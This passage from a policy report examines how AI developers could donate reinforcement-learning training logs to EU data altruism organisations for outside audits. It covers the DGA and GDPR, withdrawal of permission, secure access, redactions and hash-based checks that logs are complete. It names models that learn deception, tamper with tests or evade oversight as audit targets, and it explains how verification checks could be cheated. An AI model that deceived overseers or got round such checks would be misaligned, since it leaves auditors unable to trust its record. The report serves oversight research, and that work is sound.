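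"Public interest" is also a separate legal ground. It requires a basis in EU or member state law, so an American statute on AI safety would not count. The EDPB lists examples of such laws from countries including Finland, France and Sweden. Private bodies can use this ground if the law covers them.

The hardest problem is sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics. Processing it requires an additional exemption, even if the organisation has a legitimate interest in the research. The main options are explicit consent, a suitable EU or national law, or proof that the person deliberately made the information public. This last exemption may cover a blogger's own post about an illness, but not a friend's post about it. People tell chatbots a great deal about their health, so a large set of real conversations will almost certainly contain sensitive data.

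Only some of these routes count as data altruism, because its definition covers only consent and permission. Donating conversations with users' consent qualifies, and so does donating anonymised transcripts by permission. Sharing identifiable transcripts on the basis of legitimate interests or public interest does not seem to qualify. Recital 50 says that data altruism would "typically" rely on consent, which leaves a little room to argue otherwise, but a recital cannot widen the definition in Article 2.

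A registered organisation could still handle transcripts on another legal ground, but it would have to keep that work functionally separate from its altruism work. Researchers might then have to study one training run through two structures, with the loss curves in one and the identifiable transcripts in the other. Leaving out tasks built from real people's data would be much simpler for a first project.

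### Stating the purpose in advance

Article 21(1) requires a registered organisation to explain, before any processing, which objectives of general interest the data will serve. For personal data, it must also state a specific purpose where applicable. Article 21(2) prohibits the organisation from using the data for any other objective.

Recital 46 allows permission for purposes not yet fixed, which is most naturally read as requiring the developer to know the objective but not every project. The developer could permit "scientific research into the safety of AI models" and leave the organisation to choose among applications. CMS rightly describes the organisation's duty as strict purpose limitation, but the purpose it must keep to is the objective. If a project on deception falls within that objective, the organisation does not need the developer's approval for it.

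A developer can also choose a much narrower objective, since recital 50 leaves limits on non-personal data to the permission. The developer might allow research into wasted computing power but not into misconduct by the model. Article 21 would not prevent this, so the intermediary would have to refuse the logs or publish the restriction. Article 21(2) forbids misleading marketing to obtain data. An intermediary should not, for instance, ask users to donate conversations for "AI safety" if the developer will also use them to improve its product.

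Article 21's ban on other uses applies to the organisation, not directly to researchers. A researcher who copied a scoring method for a rival company might breach a contract or trade secrets law, but would not breach Article 21. The intermediary therefore needs a contract with each researcher that repeats the limits in the permission.

An organisation that processes data outside the EU must also tell people the location and the objective in advance. If it helps others to do so, it must specify the country where relevant. If an American university read logs held in Europe, the permission would have to mention this, and the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad would also apply to any personal data.

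### Whether an audit is scientific research

The DGA does not define scientific research. This hardly matters for non-personal logs, because an audit of a powerful AI model could serve the general interest even if a court decided that it was not science. But the GDPR's presumption of compatibility and its lighter rules on erasure apply to personal data only if the work is genuine research.

The EDPB proposes six factors. Research that satisfies all of them can be presumed scientific, while anything else needs a specific justification. Applied to training logs, they would favour some audits and count against others:

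- *Method:* a plan to compare the rewards for honest and deceptive attempts would satisfy this, but an unplanned search for embarrassing quotations would not.
- *Ethical standards:* a university's ethics board could review the project, or the intermediary could set up its own.
- *Verifiability:* others must be able to criticise the methods and conclusions. The EDPB allows limits to protect trade secrets.
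- *Independence:* researchers must be free to define their questions and publish their results, and must have suitable qualifications or experience.
- *Objective:* the work must aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also serve a commercial interest.
- *Contribution:* the project must have the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in a new way.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI, with outside funding, ethical review and a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB considers this research. An AI safety study of whether faulty scoring programs train models to deceive should qualify for the same reasons.

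A check on whether one company followed its own safety policy in March is less certain to count as research. The auditor might work carefully and publish everything, but would be applying a known standard to a single case. The project would have a better claim if it also tested a general question, such as whether pauses in training reduce later misconduct.

Lack of independence could be the main weakness of audits by invitation. METR's agreement with OpenAI fixed seven questions in advance and let the company redact the report. Such terms do not necessarily disqualify a project, but they weaken its claim to scientific freedom. An intermediary that handles personal data therefore has both a legal and a scientific reason to resist a developer's control over questions and findings.

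Managing an archive can itself count as research processing. The EDPB gives the example of a public agency that lets qualified researchers study pupils' records in a secure environment, provided they submit a research plan and make their results public. A training-log intermediary would lack the agency's legal mandate but could easily copy its conditions of access.

All of this could change, because EU legislators are writing a definition of scientific research into the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the main disagreements in the European Parliament. Some amendments would confirm that developing and testing AI can be research, while others would exclude AI development, training or optimisation. Reading logs is none of these, but an ablation might be excluded because it involves retraining a model. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the work,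 would limit the definition to autonomous work in the public interest. That would suit a non-profit intermediary better than a developer's own staff.

The presidency of the Council of the EU suggested a definition close to the EDPB's, based on principles such as independence, method and verifiable results. On 27 November 2026 Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomed the Council's progress but asked legislators to also cover reproducibility research. This would help a second team repeating an audit of the same logs, because the team might discover nothing new. Negotiators had not yet settled the definition.

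### When a finding could lead to enforcement

Before donating logs, developers will worry that a researcher might discover they broke the law. The consequences of such a discovery depend on who uses the logs and for what purpose.

If a researcher publishes a paper and a regulator then opens a case, the data altruism organisation has still used the logs only for research. Article 21(2) restricts how the organisation uses donated data, but it does not make the findings confidential. Permission for research should therefore cover a study whose conclusions might lead to a fine.

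Giving the regulator the raw logs, however, would be a new use, and the intermediary should not volunteer them unless the permission allows it. If the logs contain personal data, the GDPR's presumption would not help, since it covers a change of purpose to research, not from research to enforcement. A permission limited to scientific research would also not clearly cover a project that a regulator commissioned to collect evidence, even if the project served the general interest.

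The organisation also cannot promise to keep logs from the authorities in every case. The DGA does not displace laws on criminal investigations, so a court could still order the organisation to hand over logs. Article 31 places additional limits on foreign orders for non-personal data held in the EU. An order from an American court, for example, must be based on an international agreement or, if complying would risk a conflict with EU or national law, meet conditions such as being specific and proportionate. The organisation must tell the data holder before it complies, unless the request is for law enforcement and secrecy is necessary.

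A developer might seek a contract clause that bars researchers from reporting anything to a regulator. An intermediary should reject that clause, because a researcher who found evidence of imminent danger would have to choose between honouring the contract and protecting the public. A fairer compromise would let researchers report their findings to anyone but keep the raw logs in the archive unless the law requires their release.

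### The withdrawal problem

Article 21(3) requires a registered organisation to provide tools for "easy withdrawal" of consent or permission. This protects people who donate medical records and later change their minds, but it also lets a developer easily stop an investigation by withdrawing permission to use its logs.

Suppose a researcher halfway through a twelve-week project finds that a training run rewarded deception. The developer hears about this and withdraws its permission the next morning. The developer does not have to give a reason, and recital 52 mentions a mechanism for companies to withdraw. The researcher may then have a worrying early result and no way to check it.

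Under this rule, researchers lose all the data if the developer withdraws, but only about one ten-thousandth of the conversations if one of 10,000 users does. If a user's task is deleted, researchers could still compare the model's attempts at other tasks.

Consent and permission also differ in law. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Earlier processing stays lawful, but the organisation must stop using the data and then delete or anonymise it unless it has another legal ground. It can refuse to erase data needed for research only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In an EDPB example about software, an institute refuses to remove a developer's former first name because it is studying the program's exact history. Deleting one person's data from the logs of thousands of chatbot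 users would rarely do comparable damage to a study.

The DGA is much less specific about permission. It requires that permission be easy to withdraw, but does not state when withdrawal takes effect or what happens to existing copies and results. An intermediary could use this gap to protect research, though some ways of doing so fit the text better than others.

*A fixed term* during which the developer cannot withdraw would give researchers the most certainty, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 21(3), which requires a tool for easy withdrawal. The tool would be of little use if a contract forbade withdrawal. One could argue that the article concerns only the tool, and that a company with legal advice is free to bind itself. An authority might accept this argument, but a registered organisation that relied on it would risk losing its label.

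An unregistered non-profit would not have this difficulty, because Article 21 applies only to recognised organisations. It could accept a three-year licence to non-personal logs, with no right for the developer to cancel. Registration therefore weakens the intermediary on this point, and the founders would have to decide whether the label and official supervision were worth that disadvantage.

*A notice period* is easier to defend. A developer could withdraw by filling in a short form, without giving reasons, but projects already under way would continue for 90 days. "Easy" most naturally describes the effort of withdrawing, not how soon the withdrawal takes effect, though no court has confirmed this reading. The researcher in the example could finish the remaining six weeks of work and have almost seven weeks for checks. A two-year notice period, however, would look like a fixed term, and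 no notice period could apply to a user's consent.

*Retained copies* are more doubtful. EU law counts storage as processing, so an organisation that keeps a sealed copy after permission has ended is still processing the data. Article 21(2) limits the organisation to objectives that the data holder "allows", and the present tense suggests that permission must still be in force. A permission could include a separate right to keep a copy for verification, but the developer could presumably withdraw that right too.

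The developer could instead promise to keep its own original logs for several years. This does not depend on the intermediary's permission to process the data, so it avoids the problem with Article 21(3). Researchers could not order access to the logs, but a regulator or court could if a serious dispute arose.

Researchers should be able to keep and use their results after permission is withdrawn. A count of deceptive attempts is the researcher's own work, and by analogy with the rule on consent, withdrawal should not make earlier research unlawful. Long quotations from transcripts are less clear because they copy the donated data. The permission should state that the researcher may keep and publish any extract that the intermediary approved before the withdrawal took effect.

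*Publicity* fits the text best. The intermediary could announce every withdrawal, with the date, the logs concerned and the number of active projects. The developer could still leave, but it would have to explain, for example, why it left three weeks after a project on deception began. This might deter withdrawal more than a contract would, at least for a company that advertises its commitment to safety.

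An intermediary could check results and release them to the researcher before telling the developer what they are. This works only if the intermediary holds its own copy of the logs. When researchers work on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to see their searches and can cut off access during the notice period. The intermediary could then sue for breach of contract, but the research might be over by the time it won.

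### A permission for one training run

In this fictional example, a reinforcement learning run on programming tasks lasted from 1 March to 30 April 2026 and produced two million transcripts. The intermediary is registered and holds a copy of the logs. The developer has removed every task built from user conversations and replaced names and contact details in public code.

1. *Records.* The developer permits the intermediary to store and process the run's transcripts, automatic rewards, scoring program, configuration files and loss curves. It confirms that it has the right to share them and lists every group of tasks it has left out.
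2. *Purpose.* The intermediary may use the records for scientific research into whether, how and why the run encouraged deception, tampering with tests or evasion of human oversight. This includes projects that nobody has yet proposed, and attempts to reproduce earlier findings.
3. *Users.* The intermediary may admit any qualified researcher in the EU, the United Kingdom or the United States who meets its published criteria and does not work for a frontier developer. The developer may report a conflict of interest but may not veto an applicant.
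4. *Exclusions.* Nobody may use the records to build or improve a commercial model, copy the tasks for a competitor or try to identify a person. Researchers may not give raw records to others unless the law requires it.
5. *Findings.* Researchers may publish their results and report them to any public authority. The intermediary may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not a conclusion because it is unfavourable.
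6. *Personal data.* This permission covers no personal data. If someone finds any, the intermediary will block that transcript and then anonymise or delete it.
7. *Duration.* The permission lasts for three years from 1 January 2027. The intermediary may approve new projects during the first 30 months.
8. *Withdrawal.* The developer may withdraw at any time through a one-page form, without giving reasons. The intermediary will then approve no new projects. Existing projects may continue for 90 days, after which the intermediary will delete its copy.
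9. *After withdrawal.* Researchers may keep and publish the results and extracts that the intermediary has already approved. The developer will preserve its original records for three years. The intermediary will publish the date of withdrawal and the number of projects affected.
10. *Emergencies.* If a security breach exposes the records, the intermediary will suspend access to the affected part at once. An independent expert will decide within ten working days whether access can resume, and the notice period will not run during the suspension.
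11. *Payment.* The developer may recover the cost of preparing and copying the records, and nothing more.

The purpose is broad enough to permit unexpected questions but would not cover research into, for example, the run's energy use. The developer could reasonably accept that limit, since the purpose covers the misconduct that outsiders most need to study. It might object more strongly to clause 3, because a researcher it distrusts could gain access. Clause 8 is the least certain legally. If an authority decided that permission must end immediately, researchers would lose the 90 days but keep the results they had already cleared. They should therefore submit important findings for clearance as they go rather than at the end of the project.

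## Access in a secure environment and checks that logs are complete

Once a developer gives permission, researchers need somewhere to work on the logs and some reason to believe that the logs are genuine. The Data Governance Act (DGA) gives some guidance on secure access but does not address whether donated data is true or complete.

### What the law leaves open

Under the DGA, researchers can use logs without downloading them, for instance in a secure processing environment. Article 2(20) lets the provider of such an environment control the calculation of new data, so the provider supervises even a simple count of deceptive attempts.

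Recital 46 suggests a secure environment that the altruism organisation itself operates. If the developer operated it instead, the developer could decide what researchers display, calculate and take away, unless a contract prevented this.

The same recital also recommends an ethics board, but neither the board nor this environment is compulsory. The binding rule, Article 21(4), requires only "an appropriate level of security" for non-personal data. Unless the Commission's rulebook adds more detail, an intermediary can choose its own design or borrow from the DGA's stricter rules for public bodies. Under those rules, a public body can require researchers to work on its premises only if remote access would endanger other people's rights and interests.

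### From application to publication

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether the fictional programming run described earlier, with its two million transcripts, rewarded tampering with tests. The DGA prescribes no procedure for this, so the following steps are a proposal, partly adapted from the public-sector rules.

1. *Application.* The intermediary publishes a catalogue of its logs, with their formats and sizes. The researcher submits a question, a method, a list of the records needed and the sources of funding.
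2. *Vetting.* Staff check the researcher's identity, skills and security arrangements. The ethics board considers whether the project fits the permitted purpose and whether it could harm anyone. Public bodies have two months to decide on a request, plus up to 30 days if it is exceptionally large or complex, and the intermediary could adopt the same limits.
3. *Conflict check.* The researcher and the reviewers declare any ties to the developer or its rivals. The developer sees the applicant's name and can report any tie they have left out.
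4. *Approved queries.* The researcher writes a search program using mock transcripts in the same format as the real ones. The intermediary reads the program before running it. Approval should cover a type of analysis rather than every line of code, because surprising results need quick follow-up.
5. *Supervised analysis.* The researcher works in an environment with no internet connection, where software records each search. The researcher also reads a random sample of the flagged transcripts to see how often the program was wrong.
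6. *Output check.* A member of staff who did not work on the project examines every table, quotation and piece of code before it leaves.
7. *Publication.* The developer has 20 working days to correct factual errors and request redactions. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. The researcher then publishes, whatever the result.

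Checking outputs is difficult because results that are harmless separately can reveal a secret in combination. If one table shows 1,240 cases of tampering across 500 tasks, and another shows 1,198 across the same tasks without task 17, anyone can work out that task 17 produced 42. The person checking results therefore needs a record of all results already released, including those from other projects. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) treats outside evaluation as a problem of information flow, in which safeguards must both keep intruders out and limit what people can learn from the work they have permission to do.

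### Three places to keep the logs

The intermediary could hold a copy of the logs, send queries to the developer's machines, or arrange visits to a reading room at the developer's offices. The ratings below are judgements because nobody has compared these designs on training logs.

| Design | Security | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs deposited with the intermediary | Creates a second copy for thieves to target, so the intermediary needs defences close to the developer's own | High for the intermediary, which pays for secure machines and the computing to search them | Strongest: the developer does not see the searches and cannot cut them off overnight |
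| Logs kept by the developer and queried remotely | No second copy, though results can still leak secrets | Moderate: the developer maintains one interface that many researchers share | Weaker: the developer may see the questions, and can refuse or delay them |
| Reading room at the developer | No files leave the building, but people remember what they read | Low to set up and high for each project, because of travel and supervision | Weakest: the developer controls the building, the machines and the timetable |

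Goyal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. An intermediary that held its own copy of the logs could give researchers some of the embedded evaluators' access and some of the outside auditors' independence.

File size also affects the choice. If each of the two million transcripts takes up 80 kilobytes, the set comes to 160 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a researcher might want dozens of them. The theft of a checkpoint would also harm the developer far more than the theft of a set of transcripts.

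The best arrangement is therefore probably a mixture. The developer would deposit transcripts, rewards, configuration files and loss curves with the intermediary, and answer remote queries to its checkpoints. Researchers would use the reading room only for the most sensitive incident notes. Gomez and colleagues list comparable options for companies' own auditors, including tiered access, clean rooms, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can query a system. A cautious developer would probably offer only remote queries at first. That would be a reasonable start if the intermediary, rather than the developer, approved them.

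### Trials of remote access

Remote queries already work on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from OpenMined, a non-profit. With this software, a researcher sends a question to the data's owner and, if the owner approves it, receives the answer but not the data.

The French video platform Dailymotion used this system in 2023, in a project of the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data for writing their code. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, and the researchers found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the real data, the project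 avoided an extensive legal review.

The other trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. It used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can keep its contents hidden even from the computer's owner and certify which program it ran. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied a set of biology questions, and neither could see the other's material. The enclave ran only code that both had approved. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

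These trials show that the basic procedure works, but they are weak evidence that it would work for training logs. The Dailymotion researchers asked one well-defined question of a table of data, whereas someone investigating an incident has to follow unexpected leads through long transcripts. The enclave trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and both the model and the questions were already public. Beers and Toner consider the basic research problems solved but say that the largest models would need significant engineering work. In OpenMined's projects up to that point, the data owner could also refuse any question.

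Remote access can also reveal the researcher's questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) identifies this weakness in many proposals for secure audits, which otherwise protect the developer's secrets. A company that saw a researcher searching the logs for tampering with tests could prepare its public response or withdraw its permission before the researcher had a result.

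A developer that cannot see the search program cannot check whether the program copies the developer's secrets. This is a good reason to have an intermediary, whose staff could inspect the program on the developer's behalf without revealing the researcher's question. Enclave software could then certify to the developer that only a program approved by the intermediary had run.

An AI system might eventually do much of the reading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described systems that would work through sensitive data and release only a harmless final result, and estimated that they were one to four years away. Such a system would have to resist manipulation, especially when reading training transcripts, because another model wrote them and they could contain misleading text.

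### Disputes over redactions

Research on training logs could expose personal data, hazardous content, security details or trade secrets, and no one person should decide about all four.

The intermediary should make the final decision about personal data, since the developer cannot waive other people's rights. A specialist should handle hazardous content, such as working attack code or dangerous biological instructions that a model may write during training. The specialist could remove the usable details but keep the record that the model produced them and earned a high reward. The developer knows best which security details matter, such as passwords or unrepaired weaknesses, so it should be able to delay their publication for a short, fixed period.

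Trade secrets are harder, because the developer knows most about them and benefits most from defining them broadly. The DGA leaves the EU's trade secrets law, Directive 2016/943, in force. The directive protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The code of a scoring program would normally qualify. The case for protecting the finding that the program rewarded deception in 3% of attempts is much weaker, because a competitor could not build anything with it. The directive has an exception for people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, but an unnoticed fault in a scoring program might not count as misconduct.

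The DGA's public-sector rules use a broader definition of confidentiality. Recital 10 includes any information whose undue disclosure would affect a company's market position or financial health. An intermediary should not copy this definition, because almost any serious safety finding could lower a company's share price.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with METR let the company redact nearly any non-public information. A fairer contract would require the developer to mark the exact words it wants removed, give a reason from an agreed list, and suggest a replacement that preserves the researcher's conclusion. If the researcher objected, a panel of three would read the disputed passage in the secure environment and decide within ten working days. The panel could consist of a trade secrets lawyer, a security specialist and a scientist, none of them paid by the developer.

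The DGA has precedents for parts of this. When a public body prohibits the use of a result, its decision must be comprehensible to the researcher. Anyone refused access by a public body can ask for a review, which may be carried out by an impartial expert body whose decision is binding.

A developer could still challenge the panel's decisions in court. But the directive restricts disclosure without the owner's consent, so a developer that had agreed in advance to accept those decisions would probably have a weak case. The intermediary could also publish the number of redactions and the ground for each. The developer's board could receive the full text, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit reports.

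### Breaches and foreign governments

Article 21(5) requires a registered organisation to inform data holders "without delay" of any unauthorised transfer, access or use of non-personal data that it has shared. If a researcher photographed a screen showing the scoring program, the intermediary would have to tell the developer.

The article sets no deadline in hours, and it does not require the organisation to tell its supervising authority, its other donors or the public. The words "that it has shared" also leave some doubt about whether the article covers the theft of logs that no researcher has yet used. The contract should cover both cases and could set a limit of 24 hours. The GDPR has separate rules for personal data, which normally allow 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

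If the logs stay on the developer's machines, the developer would usually discover a breach first. The DGA does not require the developer to tell the intermediary, so the contract would have to require it.

Developers may also worry that foreign governments will obtain their logs. As described earlier, Article 31 sets conditions on foreign orders for non-personal data held in the EU. It also requires the organisation to take all reasonable technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where this would conflict with EU or national law. Recital 23 gives encryption as an example, and the intermediary could keep the keys in Europe. When an order meets the conditions, the organisation must hand over only the minimum that a reasonable reading of the request allows.

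This protection covers a copy in Vienna but not the original in California, which an American court can order the developer to produce. Article 31 also does not restrain governments inside the EU. A developer that deposited its logs in Vienna would bring that copy within reach of Austrian courts, and could reasonably see this as a disadvantage. Articles 21 and 31 may not last in their present form, because the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* text would repeal the DGA.

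### Commitments made during training

The DGA does not require donated data to be complete or true. A developer could delete its worst transcripts and donate the rest, and the intermediary would still comply with every article. A developer can promise in a contract that its logs are complete, but researchers need some way to test whether they are.

A partial solution is to make the developer commit to its records before anyone knows which ones will matter. The developer can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the previous one, so the last hash commits the developer to the whole history.

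In a toy hash chain, a developer logs the number of tampering attempts its staff flagged each day. Each day's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 37, adding the day's entry and dividing by 997. The chain starts at 500.

| Day | Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone later changes 340 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 37 × 500 + 12 = 18,512 | 566 | 566 |
| 2 | 340 | 37 × 566 + 340 = 21,282 | 345 | 45 |
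| 3 | 25 | 37 × 345 + 25 = 12,790 | 826 | 693 |

The developer calculates each hash and sends it to the intermediary the same day. When the developer donates the log months later, the intermediary repeats the calculation. If the developer has changed 340 to 40, the chain ends at 693 instead of 826. If it has deleted the second day, the chain ends at 30.

The toy function is easy to cheat. After changing 340 to 40, the developer could change the third entry from 25 to 158, and the chain would end at 826 again, although the second day's hash would still be wrong. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry that gives the same hash.

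The developer has to send hashes daily during the run, because if it sent only one at the end, it could first edit any entry and recalculate the whole chain. The daily hashes do not reveal the log, but an outsider could guess a simple entry by hashing every likely number and looking for a match. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

For millions of transcripts, a Merkle tree is more convenient. The developer hashes every transcript, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a transcript belongs to a set of two million, the developer supplies only about 21 other hashes, because two million is roughly 2²¹. The researcher can therefore choose transcripts at random and check that each is the one the developer originally committed to, without seeing the rest.

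*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, relies on the same principle. The trainer commits to its saved states before the auditor chooses which intervals to examine, so it cannot alter the states to suit that choice.

Commitments would also make it safer to leave logs with the developer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system for rival states in which the inspector receives only hashes. The inspected party keeps the readable records and enters randomly chosen ones into an isolated computing environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed format. An intermediary could do something much simpler by storing the hashes and asking the developer for samples of the logs.

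An entry can have a valid hash and still be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that commits to the list of documents and the starting weights, then records each step's documents, test results and new weights. These entries show whether anyone has altered the record, but not whether the training happened as recorded. If staff originally recorded 40 when the true figure was 340, the chain would preserve the false number.

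### Testing the record against the model

An auditor can use the model's weights to catch some false entries. In an approach called proof of learning, the auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next part of the training on the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The original form of this check was not secure. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to construct false logs that passed it and took less computation than honest training.

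*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method that makes forgery harder. The method derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so a developer cannot choose convenient ones. It also relies on a model's brief memorisation of data it has just trained on. For each passage, it subtracts the model's loss on that passage from its average loss on text it has not seen. On average, the difference was largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the passage. This peak is missing if a developer claims to have used data that it actually skipped.

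Tests of the method mainly used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Checking 1% of the data in each segment took about 1.3% of the computing needed for the original training. The method could detect even small amounts of missing data, but it was much less reliable at detecting secret additions, because an auditor cannot test a model's memory of documents that nobody has disclosed. Repeating the training on a segment revealed an addition of 5% from a different source if the auditor chose the right segment. Modest additions to a few segments could go undetected. The auditor also needed access to the data, code and weights, and suitable hardware to repeat parts of the training.

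*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that detects added data as well as removed data. It produces a signed, chained record of every update to the weights, with compact fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. During training, the software repeats a random sample of updates to check that each follows from its data. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, repeating 1% of updates detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, as long as there was enough to meaningfully corrupt the model. Training took at most 19% longer in the larger tests.

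Random checks are much more likely to catch repeated cheating than a single instance. As with sampling transcripts, software that reruns 1% of updates has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but only about a 10% chance if there are ten. The fingerprints add some protection, since Liu and Sharma could not substantially alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint. But their system also assumes that the trainer cannot break into the disguised program that signs the record, which would be a much less safe assumption for a frontier developer with skilled engineers and powerful AI models.

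Nobody has shown that such a method works on a frontier training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a plan for one in June 2026, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. It would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the data or the model's design. They estimate that a demonstration could be working within about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. For a run that costs $100 million, the developer would pay an extra $2 million to $10 million. Most of this would go on making the calculations exactly repeatable, because those in ordinary training on graphics chips are not.

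Checks that require an exact match may also produce false alarms. Cankaya points out that a hash can fail to match because of cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. An intermediary should find out how often innocent mismatches occur before it accuses anyone. It should also agree with the developer in advance on how to investigate any mismatch.

### Reinforcement learning records

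These methods work least well for reinforcement learning, whose records researchers would most want after an incident. Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and nobody knows that data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work. Liu and Sharma's method could in principle cover any fixed rule for updating weights, but their experiments used ordinary training on text.

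An intermediary could still partly check the logs by recomputing some of the rewards. Each day, the developer would commit to its transcripts, their rewards and the scoring program. The intermediary could later run the program on a random sample of transcripts and compare the results with the logged rewards. If all 300 transcripts in a sample matched, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the logged rewards were wrong. This would work well when the scorer runs a fixed test on code, and less well when the scorer is another model whose ratings vary.

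The check would not show that the developer had logged every attempt. Repeating some of the weight updates could help, because if a transcript used in an update were missing from the logs, the repeated update would produce different weights from the developer's. That would require access to checkpoints and much more computing, so it would probably have to take place on the developer's machines.

### Runs that nobody logged

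A developer could keep perfect records of one training run and never mention another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that if the developer produces all the commitments, it can also invent consistent ones for training that never happened. They propose an independent witness, such as a device owned by the auditor that hashes the traffic between the developer's computers during training.

Hidden training is easier to rule out for a released model. If a verified chain of updates begins with random weights and ends with exactly the weights that the company sells, it cannot have left out a stage of that model's training. The developer would have to let someone compare the hash of the final checkpoint with that of the model in use. But the chain would not cover abandoned experiments, separate models that staff used only internally, or a hidden model that had written some of the released model's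 training data.

Finding such runs requires monitoring computers rather than logs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that an inspector would have to monitor the supply chain for specialised chips to know where large training runs could take place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes ways to verify that a data centre is not training a frontier model, without revealing its confidential work. Cankaya's system would add guards, sensors and inspections. A government might impose such measures under a law or treaty, but a non-profit that relies on voluntary donations could not.

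As a more modest check, the intermediary could ask a senior executive at the developer to sign a list of every training run above a certain size in the past year, including failed runs and those for internal models. The developer would commit to the list with a hash. An employee or regulator who knew of a hidden run could then prove that the executive had signed a false statement, though the list would not expose the run by itself.

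## How data altruism has fared since 2023 and how the law is changing

Very few organisations have joined the EU's register. Ireland added its first in February 2026, 28 months after the rules began to apply, and the Law Society Gazette's *CCPC registers first ‘data-altruism’ body* (2026) reported that it was the fourth in the EU. At least 23 of the 27 member states had none.

This count understates how much data altruism takes place, because non-profits can collect donated data without registering. But judging by the count, few non-profits thought the label was worth applying for.

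### Energy bills and city data

Dublin City University runs the Irish organisation, Elec-tariffs.ie, a non-profit service through which consumers share data on their energy tariffs and usage. Consumers can use the data to find the cheapest tariff for their pattern of use, and researchers can study how people consume energy. Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) registered the service and supervises it. Only a legal person can register, and having a university operate the service is one way to meet that requirement.

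The Data Governance Act (DGA) bars people who donate data from receiving any reward beyond their costs, yet those who share their data may end up with a lower bill. The CCPC evidently did not treat a useful public service as a reward. If other authorities took the same view, an AI developer could use published research on its training logs to fix a faulty scoring program and still count as an altruistic donor. A confidential report written only for the developer would be harder to defend under the DGA's limit on rewards.

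DATALOG, a Barcelona association that Pompeu Fabra University helped to start, is closer to what an intermediary for training logs would look like. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, it gathers urban data for research on problems such as climate change, energy poverty and transport. Citizens and organisations donate data through a service called MiDATALOG, which manages their consent. Researchers can experiment with synthetic or anonymised data in a sandbox, or analyse the real data in a protected environment but cannot extract it.

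This is nearly the arrangement proposed earlier for training logs, in which researchers would write a search program using mock transcripts and the program would run in a closed environment. DATALOG is therefore a precedent for the design. The portal gives no figures for donors or research projects, so it is unclear whether the design can cope with heavy use.

Neither organisation offers a precedent for a frontier AI developer donating its reward records. Elec-tariffs.ie relies on consumers for its data. DATALOG accepts data from organisations, but its portal does not name any company that has donated, and city data is very different from reward records. Little is public about how either organisation is funded. Both have had support from a university, which may well have covered some of the staff and computing costs, so they are poor evidence that an altruism organisation can support itself.

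### Why so few have registered

The simplest explanation is that registration creates work but brings no money, data or exemption from privacy law. An organisation gets a label, a logo and recognition across the EU. In return, it must separate its data altruism work from everything else, keep records of everyone who uses the data and report every year. A university or hospital that people already trust has little reason to apply.

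This explanation is an inference from the rules, but an official evaluation of the DGA's commercial intermediaries is consistent with it. In a June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU cites the evaluation and reports that the rules were too strict for these businesses to become financially sustainable. Altruism organisations have lighter duties but fewer ways to earn money, so they probably find this at least as hard.

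The low count of four registrations also fits Ruohonen and Mickelsson's doubts about the GDPR's consent rules, but it fits several other explanations equally well. It doesn't show whether donors declined to share their data or organisations never asked them.

The European Commission was also slow to supply the tools planned under the DGA. In May 2026 the Czech regulator, CTU, still said that a common consent form "shall be established". An organisation that wanted to collect consent in several countries had to write its own form, without knowing whether each country's regulators would accept it.

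### The abandoned rulebook

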